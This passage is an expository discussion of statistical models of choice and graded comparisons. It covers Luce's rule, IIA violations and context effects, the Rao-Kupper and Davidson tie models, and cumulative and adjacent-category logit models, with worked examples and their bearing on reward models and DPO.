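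Similarity between options can also make the model's predictions wrong when there are only two options. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* give the example of someone who is equally likely to choose a trip to Rome or a trip to Paris, and who always prefers Paris plus one dollar to Paris alone. The extra dollar makes no noticeable difference when the choice is between Paris and Rome. If we set the preference for Paris plus one dollar over Paris alone at 99% instead of 100%, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that Paris plus one dollar also beats Rome 99% of the time, when the true figure is close to 50%.

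Almost any answer can be reworded, so near-duplicates are common in text. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how they affect a reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and annotators choose among two equivalent answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so the three answers are chosen 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Luce's rule, fitted to these choices, gives the less popular kind the higher reward, by log(4/3), or about 0.29. If annotators instead compare one answer of each kind, the popular kind gets the higher reward, by log(3/2), or about 0.41.

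Xu and colleagues produced the same reversal with a trained reward model. They collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4, which gave more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, following instructions that favoured detail 70% of the time, and chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases. When each of the 800 training queries contained one answer from each model, the reward model correctly predicted the choice in about 70% of new pairs. When each query contained three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, accuracy fell below 50% and the reward model scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This happened because the three GPT-4 answers shared 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer received 30%. The experiment used one main question and simulated annotators, but human annotators' choices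 would also be split among similar answers.

A related problem affects some methods that use only pairs. Xu and colleagues analyse a method that uses a language model's probability of writing an answer as that answer's weight. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that can be worded in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that can be worded in 100 ways. Given enough data, the trained model expresses the popular idea only about 13% of the time. Each wording of the popular idea is 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, as the comparisons require, but the other idea has ten times as many wordings.

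### Context effects

A *context effect* occurs when the other options available change how people choose between two options. The bus example illustrates the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. Correlated noise can explain this effect but not the *attraction effect*, in which adding a worse version of an option increases that option's share. The following example, with invented figures, comes from *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024). Offered a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee, 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. The travel agent then adds a trip to London without coffee. Hardly anyone should want it, but the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%.

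No model with fixed rewards and noise that doesn't depend on the menu can reproduce this rise, even if the noise is correlated. In such a model, adding an option can stop another from having the largest noisy reward but can never make it the largest. Adding an option therefore never raises another option's probability, a property called *regularity*. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) classes the attraction effect as a violation of regularity. The same paper describes the *compromise effect* with three cameras. People choose a cheap, low-quality camera and a middling one equally often. When an expensive, high-quality camera is added, the middling one looks like a good compromise and becomes more popular than the cheap one, although IIA requires the two to remain equally popular.

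Psychologists often design menus to produce such effects, so their experiments can't show how common the effects are elsewhere. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, compared designed menus with random ones. Participants saw a picture of a food and chose which of three or four other foods was most similar to it. In one survey, 207 people answered questions that the researchers had written in pairs, changing one option between the two versions. In one pair, adding a strawberry increased the choices of a green fruit, the kiwi, while adding a pear increased the choices of a red one, the raspberry. As with the buses, the new fruit took its share mainly from the fruit it resembled in colour. The other survey used 100 random menus of four foods, plus the three-food menus made by removing each food in turn, and collected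 about 30 answers to each question.

Statistical tests rejected IIA in both surveys. To measure the size of the violations, Corrêa and colleagues let each option's score shift at random from menu to menu. The shifts had a standard deviation of 0.29 in the designed survey and 0.21 in the random one, in each case about 14% of the spread of the scores. A shift of that size multiplies or divides an option's weight by 1.2 to 1.3. The violations were therefore modest, though no rarer on random menus.

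A mixed population can also violate IIA without any context effect. If half the commuters always drive and the other half take either bus at random, the group's choices match the expected 50%, 25% and 25%, although each person's bus choices follow Luce's rule. Corrêa and colleagues tested whether differences between participants could explain their result. They found significant differences, but these disappeared when they removed one unusual participant. A mixed population is therefore a less likely explanation, though a test with 148 people answering 20 questions each could miss small differences.

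### A test with up to sixteen options

Luce's rule can also fail for dissimilar options if the noise isn't Gumbel. The main alternative in research on perception and memory is *signal detection theory*, which keeps Thurstone's bell curves. When a person has to pick the one item they have seen before from several, the theory assumes that each item produces a noisy feeling of familiarity and that the person picks the most familiar. The parameter d′ measures how far the average familiarity of the correct item lies above that of the wrong ones, in standard deviations. In Luce's rule, β measures the corresponding gap if the correct item has a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0.

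Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023), in *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?*, tested the two models by varying the number of options. How well someone remembers an object shouldn't depend on how many wrong answers later appear beside it, so the better model is the one whose parameter stays the same as options are added. In the first experiment, 30 students saw four coloured circles for one second. After a short delay, they had to pick the colour of one circle from 2, 4, 8 or 16 colours. In the second, 30 students saw five photographs of objects in quick succession and had to pick the one they had seen from 2, 4 or 8 objects. All the options stayed on the screen, so having more of them didn't give participants more to remember. An earlier study of sounds, by Treisman and Faulkner, lacked this safeguard.

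| Experiment | Options | Average β | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 2 | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| | 4 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| | 8 | 2.85 | 1.98 |
| | 16 | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| Objects | 2 | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| | 4 | 1.96 | 1.49 |
| | 8 | 2.30 | 1.61 |

Between the smallest and largest menus, β rose by 27% in the first experiment and 35% in the second, while d′ rose by 3% and 13%. A person with the average parameters for two objects would choose correctly about 84% of the time under either model. With eight objects, the same β predicts 44% and the same d′ predicts 53%. The parameters estimated from the eight-object trials imply about 59%, so both models underestimate how well people choose from a long menu, though signal detection theory comes closer. The models differ because the Gumbel distribution has a long right tail, which makes it more likely that one of many wrong items will seem very familiar.

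Both models fitted equally well when Robinson and colleagues let the parameters vary with the number of options, but signal detection theory fitted better in both experiments when they held each parameter constant. However, in 2021 Klaus Oberauer compared many models of visual memory and found that softmax fitted better than bell-curve noise. Robinson and colleagues reply that Oberauer judged the models only by their fit and not by whether their parameters stayed constant. Robinson's results concern memory for colours and objects, and may not apply to preferences between pieces of text.

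### An approximation and its replacements

Fang and colleagues say that researchers often use the axiom despite the bus problem because it is mathematically tractable. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and Luce's rule describes the choices from all of them with the same nine free numbers as the Bradley-Terry model. It also gives a short formula for each probability, while models with bell-curve noise require an integral for menus of three or more. The rule's flaw matters least where machine-learning researchers use the rule most. Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual form of RLHF, which relies on paired comparisons. Luce's rule is harder to defend as an approximation when menus contain near-duplicates, or when researchers use data from menus of one size to predict choices from menus of another.

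De Peuter and colleagues replace the rule with a psychological model that Andrew Howes and others published in 2016. In this model, a person doesn't know exactly how much each option is worth to her. She makes a noisy estimate of each option's total value and compares the options on each attribute, such as price or quality, with occasional mistakes. She then picks the option with the highest expected value given both kinds of evidence. This can produce the attraction effect without any change in what she wants. London with coffee is at least as good as London without it in every respect, and this easy comparison is evidence that London with coffee is a good option, but it gives no such support to Paris.

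The model's probabilities have no simple formula, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They compared this model with Luce's rule and with the *linear context logit*, a variant of Luce's rule in which the average attributes of the menu change how much each attribute counts. They also combined their model with the linear context logit. The table gives each model's total loss on choices not used for fitting, so lower is better.

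| Choices | Luce's rule | Linear context logit | Human-like model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels (3 options) | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts (2 options) | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars (6 options) | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties (3 options) | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model's loss was 4% to 6% lower than that of Luce's rule on three of the data sets and 1% lower on the car data, where the linear context logit did best. Models with context effects had an advantage on the hotel and property data, because the designers had built those menus to produce such effects.

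The voting districts are a stronger test, because people chose the more compact of two districts. De Peuter and colleagues used the rewards inferred from these choices to rank six further sets of districts, and compared the results with rankings that people had made directly. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, Luce's rule scored 0.16, the linear context logit 0.29, the human-like model 0.62 and the combined model 0.53. So the choice of model can greatly affect the inferred rewards even when all the data are pairs. Part of the gap may come from the reward function that every model used, a simple weighted sum of six geometric measures. A more flexible function might do better.

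This approach is hard to apply to chatbots as it stands. Each trained network works for only one menu size and needs a list of attributes for every option, such as a hotel's price and review score. A paragraph of text has no obvious list of this kind. De Peuter and colleagues add that a suitable model would have to describe how annotators read and interpret the answers.

Other researchers have changed different parts of Luce's rule. Horan, in *Threshold Luce Rules*, combines it with Luce's 1956 theory that people can't tell options apart if their values are too close. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) studies a rule that scores options by their rank on each attribute. This rule reproduces the attraction effect, because adding a decoy that is worse than one option on some attribute raises that option's rank. It can't make a compromise option the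 most popular choice. For example, suppose there are two attributes, and first, second and third place on each earn 3, 2 and 1 points. An option that comes second on both has a weighted average of 2. Its two rivals, each first on one attribute and last on the other, have averages that add up to 4, so at least one of them scores 2 or more.

*DeepHalo* (2026) instead uses a neural network to learn context effects from data. It builds on a formula that adds adjustments to an option's basic reward, one for each other option on the menu, one for each pair of other options, and so on. A similarity effect is a negative adjustment when a similar option is present, and a compromise effect is a positive adjustment when two extremes are both present. If all the adjustments are zero, the rewards no longer depend on the menu, as in Luce's rule. The full formula can describe any pattern of choices, but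 with ten options it needs 512 numbers for each option, compared with one for Luce's rule.

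## Graded comparisons as cut-points on a scale

An annotator who tastes two nearly identical soups may prefer neither, but the Bradley-Terry model gives a tie zero probability. Rao and Kupper extended the model in 1967 to allow ties, and later statisticians extended it in the same way to answers such as "slightly better". In all these models, the annotator has a noisy impression of the reward difference and chooses a label according to where that impression falls among fixed boundaries on the scale, called *cut-points*.

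### Ties

Rao and Kupper reasoned that people miss small differences, so they proposed a "threshold of sensory perception", as Chen, Yang and colleagues recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). They assumed that a judge with threshold α prefers the first item if the reward difference she perceives is above α, prefers the second if it is below −α, and declares a tie if it is in between.

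With the Gumbel noise that leads to the Bradley-Terry model, the first item now wins only if its noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than α. This is the same as winning an ordinary comparison after a handicap of α, so

P(first preferred) = σ(s − α)

P(second preferred) = σ(−s − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(s − α) − σ(−s − α)

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes the same model in terms of strengths π. The probability that i beats j is π_i/(π_i + θπ_j), where θ = exp(α). Setting θ to 1 removes ties and reduces the model to Bradley-Terry.

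Suppose θ = 3, so α is about 1.10. Two equal items then tie half the time. If the strengths are 3 and 1, the stronger item wins with probability 3/(3 + 3) = 50%, the weaker one wins with probability 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, and the other 40% are ties. The true reward difference is log 3, or about 1.10. Discarding the ties and fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives odds of five to one and an estimated difference of 1.61. Counting each tie as half a win for each item gives 70% against 30% and an estimate of 0.85. Davidson's 1970 model keeps the odds among decided comparisons at three to one, as Luce's choice axiom requires.

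These errors are small when ties are rare. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analysed a survey that asked 303 economics students in Vienna to compare six foreign universities in pairs and say where they would rather spend a semester. About 11% of the answers were "no preference". With Thurstone's bell curves instead of Gumbel noise, counting ties as half-wins gave almost the same rewards as a model with a threshold, and the same ranking. Cattelan warns that the results can differ when ties are common.

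Noor and Aslam (2013), in *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons*, fitted the Rao-Kupper model to 300 comparisons of five items, 30 for each pair. The model predicted 43.6 ties and there were 43. This agreement means little, because the threshold could be adjusted to match the number of ties. A better test is whether ties are more common between closely matched items. The model predicted 2.5 ties for the most one-sided pair and 5.3 for the closest, and the judges gave 3 and 4. The overall fit was good, but each pair had too few ties for this to be a strong test.

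Researchers now also use models that allow ties for AI systems. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the Rao-Kupper model to score a language model's moral arguments, because the tournament between the arguments produces ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties to human preferences.

Many developers discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues tested the alternatives with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an answer's reward from how much more probable training has made that answer. For each source sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them with an automatic measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a near-tie.

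Adding the near-ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, made the trained model's translations worse. Marking them as ties and using the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model avoided this decline. But the ties came from a scoring program, and Chen and colleagues set θ to 3 rather than estimating it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people use a "no preference" option.

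### Any number of labels

The Rao-Kupper model has two cut-points, −α and α, which divide the scale into three parts. Five labels need four cut-points. Gerhard Tutz published the general model in *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986). He derived it from random utilities, which are rewards plus noise.

Number the labels from 1 to K, from "much worse" to "much better", where each label describes the first item compared with the second. Call the cut-points c_1 to c_(K−1), in increasing order. The annotator gives label k when her impression lies between c_(k−1) and c_k. By the handicap argument, her impression exceeds c_k with probability σ(s − c_k). The probability that it doesn't is

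P(label k or lower) = σ(c_k − s)

Subtracting the probability of all the lower labels leaves the probability of label k alone:

P(label k) = σ(c_k − s) − σ(c_(k−1) − s)

For the lowest label, there is nothing to subtract, and for the highest label, the first term is 1. Statisticians call this the *cumulative logit model* because the log-odds ("logit") of an answer at or below label k are c_k − s.

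With two labels and a single cut-point at zero, the second item wins with probability σ(−s) and the first with probability 1 − σ(−s) = σ(s), which is the Bradley-Terry model. With three labels and cut-points at −α and α, the formula gives the Rao-Kupper model. *Modelling Comparison Data with Ordinal Response* (Casalicchio, 2013) shows that the same derivation works for other kinds of noise, as long as the difference between the two items' noise is symmetric around zero. Normally distributed noise gives the cumulative probit model, which extends Thurstone's model to more than two labels.

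Merging two neighbouring labels only removes the cut-point between them. As Agresti notes in *Modelling Ordered Categorical Data* (1999), a cumulative model that holds for one set of labels still holds after merging, and its effects stay the same. A survey with five labels and a survey with three should therefore give the same rewards, apart from sampling error.

Discarding all but the "much" labels, by contrast, exaggerates reward differences under the cumulative model. Suppose s = 1.2 and the outer cut-points are at −1.5 and 1.5. "Much better" then has a probability of 42.6% and "much worse" 6.3%, odds of 6.8 to one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to these answers would put the reward difference at 1.91 instead of 1.2. The study of chatbots with memory trained its model on such a selection. If its annotators followed the cumulative model, the selection exaggerated the reward differences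 but left the order of the items unchanged.

### The same rewards, different labels

With the same reward difference of 1.2 and cut-points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of "much worse" is σ(−1.5 − 1.2) = σ(−2.7), or about 6%. The probability of "slightly worse" or lower is σ(−1.7), or about 15%, which leaves 9% for "slightly worse" itself. The first row of the table shows the probabilities of the other labels, calculated in the same way. The other two rows use the same reward difference with different cut-points.

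| Cut-points | Much worse | Slightly worse | About the same | Slightly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 6% | 9% | 18% | 24% | 43% |
| −2.5, −1, 1, 2.5 (cautious) | 2% | 8% | 35% | 34% | 21% |
| −0.8, −0.2, 0.2, 0.8 (bold) | 12% | 8% | 7% | 13% | 60% |

The cautious annotator says "much better" half as often as the first annotator and "about the same" twice as often, although all three annotators have the same rewards and the same noise. If a researcher scores the labels from −2 to 2, the average is 0.88 for the first annotator, 0.64 for the cautious one and 1.01 for the bold one. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that the three differ in how much they prefer the item.

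The full set of answers can distinguish caution from a weak preference. With the first annotator's cut-points, a reward difference of only 0.2 would also produce "much better" 21% of the time, but it would produce "much worse" 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the cautious annotator. Researchers therefore estimate the cut-points from the data along with the model's other parameters, as *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this while training a neural network to supply the rewards.

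Graded answers can also prevent some of the infinite estimates that the Bradley-Terry model produces. Suppose A beats B five times out of five, but all five answers are "slightly better", and data from other pairs put the cut-points around this label at 0.5 and 1.5. The likelihood is highest at a difference of 1.0, because a larger difference would make "much better" more likely. If all five answers were "much better", the estimate would still be infinite.

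### What the representation theorem establishes

Tutz's 1986 paper includes a *representation theorem*. Such a theorem states conditions on the answer probabilities that all hold if and only if some set of values for the model's hidden numbers, here the rewards, reproduces every probability.

Hamerle and Tutz (1980), in *Goodness of Fit Tests for Probabilistic Measurement Models*, proved a version for the Bradley-Terry model, where the condition is that log-odds add up along chains of items. For ten items, this gives 36 independent equations, which is the number of pairs (45) minus the number of free rewards (nine).

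Researchers can test such equations without estimating any rewards. Hamerle and Tutz tested a related model this way, with an experiment in which people judged which of two lamps had gone out first. The model set the log-odds of a correct answer equal to one number for the person's attention minus another for the difficulty of the task. The data narrowly contradicted the model. If it were true, chance would produce a discrepancy that large just under 5% of the time.

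The cumulative formula places further conditions on graded answers. The log-odds of an answer above label k are s − c_k, so the gap between the log-odds at two cut-points must be the same for every pair. In the example, the log-odds are 0.7 for "slightly better" or higher and −0.3 for "much better", a gap of 1. Suppose the first item of another pair is rated at least slightly better in 88% of answers, which is log-odds of 2. Under the model, "much better" must then have log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%. If the true figure is 50%, no choice of rewards can fit both percentages with these cut-points.

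Tutz also found that the probabilities determine the rewards except for an added constant, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the cut-points are symmetric around zero, the probabilities determine them too.

Labels that have only an order can yield distances between rewards because the model assumes a distribution for the noise. How often an annotator's answers to the same pair fall on each side of a cut-point shows how far the reward difference lies from that cut-point, in units of the noise. Normally distributed noise would give somewhat different distances. The theorem also does not show that annotators really have impressions and cut-points, because some other process could produce the same probabilities.

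### One set of cut-points for all pairs

The model assumes that "slightly better" covers the same range of reward differences whatever the two items are. The university survey provides a test. Cattelan's fitted rewards place Milan 0.09 below Barcelona and 0.08 below St. Gallen, so the model predicts "no preference" in about 12% of answers for both pairs. But 22% of the students had no preference between Milan and Barcelona, and only 9% had none between Milan and St. Gallen. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason is that some students didn't want to go to either Milan or Barcelona, and so never compared them closely.

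Cattelan mentions models in which the cut-points depend on the items. These models need many more numbers. With five labels and symmetric cut-points, two numbers are enough if all pairs share them, but separate cut-points for each of the 45 pairs of ten items would take 90. For chatbot answers, a pair may appear only once, which is too little data to estimate its cut-points. "Slightly better" would also no longer mean the same range of reward differences for every pair.

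Cut-points may also vary between annotators, as in the table above. If they do, a single set of cut-points describes the pooled answers but may not fit any individual annotator.

### Swapping the two items

"A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" describe the same preference, so the model should give them the same probability. With A first, "much better" has probability σ(s − c_4). With B first, the reward difference is −s, and "much worse" has probability σ(c_1 + s). These probabilities are equal for every s only if c_1 = −c_4, and by the same argument c_2 = −c_3. With an even number of labels, the middle cut-point must be zero. Symmetry therefore leaves two free cut-points for five labels and one for four.

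Annotators who favour whichever item comes first violate this symmetry. Schauberger and Tutz (2017), in *BTLLasso*, handle this by adding a number δ to the reward difference in favour of the first item, which moves all the cut-points by the same amount.

Tutz and Schauberger (2014), in *Extended Ordered Paired Comparison Models with Application to Football Data*, estimated such a shift for the 2012–13 season of the German football league, with the home team as the first item. They used five results: a home or away win by at least two goals, a home or away win by one goal, and a draw. The cut-points were at ±0.65 and ±1.66, and the home advantage was 0.293. Between equally strong teams, the home side therefore wins 41% of matches and the away side 28%, with 31% draws. Without the home advantage, each side would win 34%.

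The correction adds only one parameter, but researchers still need to shuffle the order, as in the kidney study, to tell the bias from a real preference. Even with shuffling, the bias distorts the estimate if the model leaves out δ. Suppose there are two labels, with s = 1.2 and δ = 1. The better item wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. The average of 73% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.97, so the bias makes the annotator look less consistent than she is. A bias the size of the football home advantage would lower the estimate only to 1.18.

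The advantage of coming first may also differ between items. Tutz and Schauberger gave each of the 18 teams its own home advantage, which added 17 parameters. The evidence for this was mixed. If all the teams had the same advantage, differences as large as those observed would arise about 10% of the time with the five result categories, and about 2% of the time with only wins, draws and losses. The more flexible model also gives each team separate home and away strengths, so it no longer produces a single ranking. Hannover ranked fourth at home and seventeenth away, and Wolfsburg the reverse.

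### Noise that doesn't depend on the pair

Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, states the assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair. This assumption could easily fail for text, because two long technical answers are probably harder to judge than two short jokes, even if the reward difference is the same.

Doubling the noise in the worked example would raise "much better" from 43% to 46% and "much worse" from 6% to 21%. A model with fixed noise can't produce both increases. To match the 46%, it would need a reward difference of 1.35, which implies "much worse" only 5% of the time. A group split between strong, opposite preferences would also give many answers at both ends of the scale. The pooled labels alone may not be enough to tell whether people find a pair hard to judge or strongly disagree about it.

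Agresti's 1999 survey mentions two remedies for a poor fit, one of which is to add parameters for the amount of noise. Estimating these separately for each pair requires many judgements of the same pair, so in practice the parameters have to depend on a few known features, such as the length of the answers.

The other remedy lets the reward difference have a different effect at each cut-point, but this can produce negative probabilities. Suppose the log-odds are s − 0.5 for "slightly better" or higher, and 2s − 1.5 for "much better". At s = 1.2 the probabilities are 67% and 71%, which would leave −4% for "slightly better" alone. A single reward difference would also no longer explain all the labels.

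When the same person judges many pairs, the noise in their answers can also be correlated. Agresti notes that treating such answers as independent still gives estimates that approach the correct values as the number of annotators grows, provided the model describes the answers to each pair correctly. But the usual standard errors are not valid.

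## Graded comparisons as a choice among labels

In the cumulative logit model, a graded answer depends on which fixed boundaries the annotator's impression fell between. An annotator might instead look over the available labels and choose, with some randomness, the one that seems to describe the comparison best. The Luce-Shepard response model describes graded answers this way, applying Luce's rule to the choice of a label as it would apply to the choice of a drink or a bus. Under one assumption about similarity, the model yields Bradley-Terry.

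### Bias times similarity

The model gives each label two ingredients. The *response bias* b_k is the annotator's tendency to use label k whatever she is judging. The similarity η_ik measures how well label k suits the thing judged, i. The probability of choosing label k is

P(label k for i) = b_k η_ik / (sum over j of b_j η_ij)

On its own, this formula fits any data, because one could set every bias to 1 and every similarity to the observed share of answers. It becomes testable only with an assumption about similarity. Shepard's exponential rule sets similarity to η = exp(−d), where d is the psychological distance. Later researchers often used the square of the distance, η = exp(−d²), which gives a bell-shaped curve called *Gaussian similarity*. The two curves look alike but lead to very different predictions about graded judgements.

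Statisticians arrived at the Gaussian version separately. *Distance Association Models* describes a method that Takane and others published in 1987 for sorting things into categories. Each category has a weight, equal to a bias multiplied by exp(−d²), and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of the weights for all categories.

### A derivation of Bradley-Terry

To apply the model to comparisons, give each label an *anchor* c_k, the reward difference that it describes best. "About the same" might have its anchor at 0 and "slightly better" at 1. The distance between a comparison and a label is then the gap between s and c_k. Let similarity be Gaussian:

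η = exp(−(s − c_k)²/2)

Multiplying out the square gives

−(s − c_k)²/2 = −s²/2 + c_k s − c_k²/2

The term −s²/2 is the same for every label, so it cancels when the formula divides by the sum. What remains is

P(label k) ∝ b_k × exp(−c_k²/2) × exp(c_k s)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The log-odds of label k+1 against label k are therefore

(c_(k+1) − c_k) × (s − m_k) + log(b_(k+1)/b_k)

where m_k is the midpoint between the two anchors. This is a straight line in s, and the distance between the anchors is its slope.

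Suppose there are only two labels, "worse" at −1/2 and "better" at 1/2, with equal bias. The anchors are 1 apart, their midpoint is 0 and the bias term vanishes, so the log-odds of "better" equal s, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

With more labels and anchors 1 apart, s has the same slope in the log-odds of every pair of neighbouring labels. Statisticians call this the *adjacent-category logit model*. *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* (2020) explains that in models of this kind, a one-unit increase in the explanatory variable multiplies the odds of each label against the one below by the same factor. Here the explanatory variable is s and the factor is e.

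With five labels anchored at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, equal bias, and the reward difference of 1.2 from the previous section, the similarity to "much better", whose anchor is 2, is exp(−0.8²/2), or about 0.726. The five similarities add up to 2.288, so "much better" has a probability of 31.7%. The midpoints between the anchors are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the same as the earlier cut-points, so we can compare the two models directly.

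| Model | Much worse | Slightly worse | About the same | Slightly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among labels | 0.3% | 3.9% | 21.3% | 42.8% | 31.7% |
| Cut-points | 6.3% | 9.1% | 17.7% | 24.3% | 42.6% |

The rows differ because the four numbers have different meanings in the two models. In the cut-point model, 1.5 is the reward difference at which "much better" is as likely as all the other labels together. In the adjacent-category model, 1.5 is the reward difference at which "much better" is as likely as "slightly better".

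The unit of reward also differs from that of the cut-point model. With anchors 1 apart, the log-odds of "slightly better" against "slightly worse" are 2s, and those of "much better" against "much worse" are 4s. At s = 1.2, the odds are 11 to 1 and 121 to 1. In the cut-point model, the odds between the two "much" labels are only 6.8 to 1. A reward difference of 1.2 therefore represents a much stronger preference here than in the cut-point model, so the raw numbers should not be compared across the two.

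### What a response bias can and can't explain

Doubling the bias towards one label doubles its odds against every other label, at every reward difference. Suppose a second annotator is reluctant to use strong words, and her bias towards each "much" label is half the first annotator's. At s = 1.2 she answers "much better" 19% of the time instead of 32%, and "slightly better" 51% of the time instead of 43%. The odds of "much better" against "much worse" stay at 121 to one because both biases are halved. A weaker preference would lower those odds, so a researcher with enough answers could distinguish it from her caution.

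Fitting a separate bias for each annotator and label requires many parameters. *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* describes a version of the adjacent-category model that needs fewer. It adds one quantity, calculated from a person's characteristics, that shifts their answers towards the middle labels or towards the extremes.

If swapping the two items should make no difference, the anchors must be symmetric around zero and the bias towards "much better" must equal the bias towards "much worse". This fixes the middle of the scale but not the meaning of the biases, because the derivation multiplies b_k by exp(−c_k²/2) and we can estimate only their product from the data. If we halve the distances between the anchors and double every reward, c_k s stays the same, and a new set of biases makes up for the change in exp(−c_k²/2). So whether an annotator is "biased towards strong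 labels" depends partly on the researcher's choice of unit for reward. Comparisons between annotators are safer, because the same convention applies to all of them.

### Why exponential similarity hits a ceiling

Shepard's original exponential doesn't lead to Bradley-Terry. When s is above the highest anchor, its distance from each label is s − c_k, so the similarities are exp(c_k) × exp(−s). The factor exp(−s) cancels, and the label probabilities no longer depend on s. The table shows the probability of "much better" under both curves, with the same five anchors and equal bias.

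| Reward difference | Gaussian similarity | Exponential similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 26% |
| 2 | 57% | 64% |
| 4 | 92% | 64% |
| 6 | 99% | 64% |

Under exponential similarity, an annotator comparing a correct proof with a page of gibberish would call the proof "much better" 64% of the time and "slightly better" 23% of the time. Making similarity fall twice as fast raises the maximum probability of "much better" to 86%, but that probability still stays constant beyond the last anchor. With only two labels, at −1/2 and 1/2, and similarity falling at the original rate, the probability of choosing the better item never exceeds 73%.

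The flat stretch is also a problem for estimation. Reward differences of 2 and 6 lead to identical predictions, so no number of answers could distinguish them. The log-odds of any two neighbouring labels change only while s is between their anchors, which makes the exponential version easy to test, as an experiment on loudness shows below.

### Davidson's model of ties

With three labels, as *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) notes, the adjacent-category model is Davidson's 1970 model of ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, state it in terms of the strengths π. The three probabilities are proportional to

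i wins: π_i    j wins: π_j    tie: ν √(π_i π_j)

where ν sets how common ties are. Two equal items tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). Dividing all three weights by √(π_i π_j) turns them into exp(s/2), exp(−s/2) and ν, so the anchors are at 1/2, −1/2 and 0, and ν plays the part of a bias towards the tie.

Among decided comparisons, i wins with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j), as in Bradley-Terry. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) therefore splits the model into two steps. A "gate" first determines whether there is a preference at all, with log-odds of log(2 cosh(s/2)) − log ν, where 2 cosh(s/2) = exp(s/2) + exp(−s/2). The Bradley-Terry model then determines which item wins. This description would fit an annotator who decides whether she has a preference before deciding which item she prefers better than one who applies a threshold.

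The model also partly justifies counting a tie as half a win for each side. Firth and colleagues note that estimation uses only each item's wins plus half its ties, and the total number of ties. If every item meets every other equally often, the estimated ranking is therefore the same as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. But counting ties this way can distort the sizes of the rewards. If ν = 2, for example, equal items tie half the time, and counting ties as half-wins gives i and j weights of π_i + √(π_i π_j) and π_j + √(π_i π_j), whose ratio is √(π_i/π_j). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these counts therefore halves every reward difference.

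Firth and colleagues extend the model to choices from more than two items. When someone picks the best of three answers and may name joint winners, there are seven possible outcomes. The weight of a tie is the geometric mean of the tied strengths, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many items tie. In a balanced tournament, the ranking again follows a points table, now with six points for an outright win, three each for a two-way tie and two each for a three-way tie.

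Chen and colleagues remark that the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models treat wins and ties similarly, although the models come from different considerations. The following table compares them at settings where equal items tie half the time (ν = 2 for Davidson and θ = 3 for Rao-Kupper). It matches the two models by the odds of winning among comparisons that don't end in a tie.

| Odds among decided comparisons | Ties, Davidson | Ties, Rao-Kupper |
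|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 46% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 37% | 31% |
| 100 to 1 | 17% | 7% |

Only lopsided pairs separate the models, because as pairs become more lopsided, ties become rare more slowly under Davidson's model than under Rao-Kupper. The comparisons that don't end in ties offer a second, weak test. If A beats B five to one and B beats C five to one, leaving out ties, the odds of A beating C are 25 to one under Davidson's model and 21 to one under Rao-Kupper with θ = 3. These odds correspond to winning rates of 96.2% and 95.5%, which would take thousands of comparisons of A with C to tell apart.

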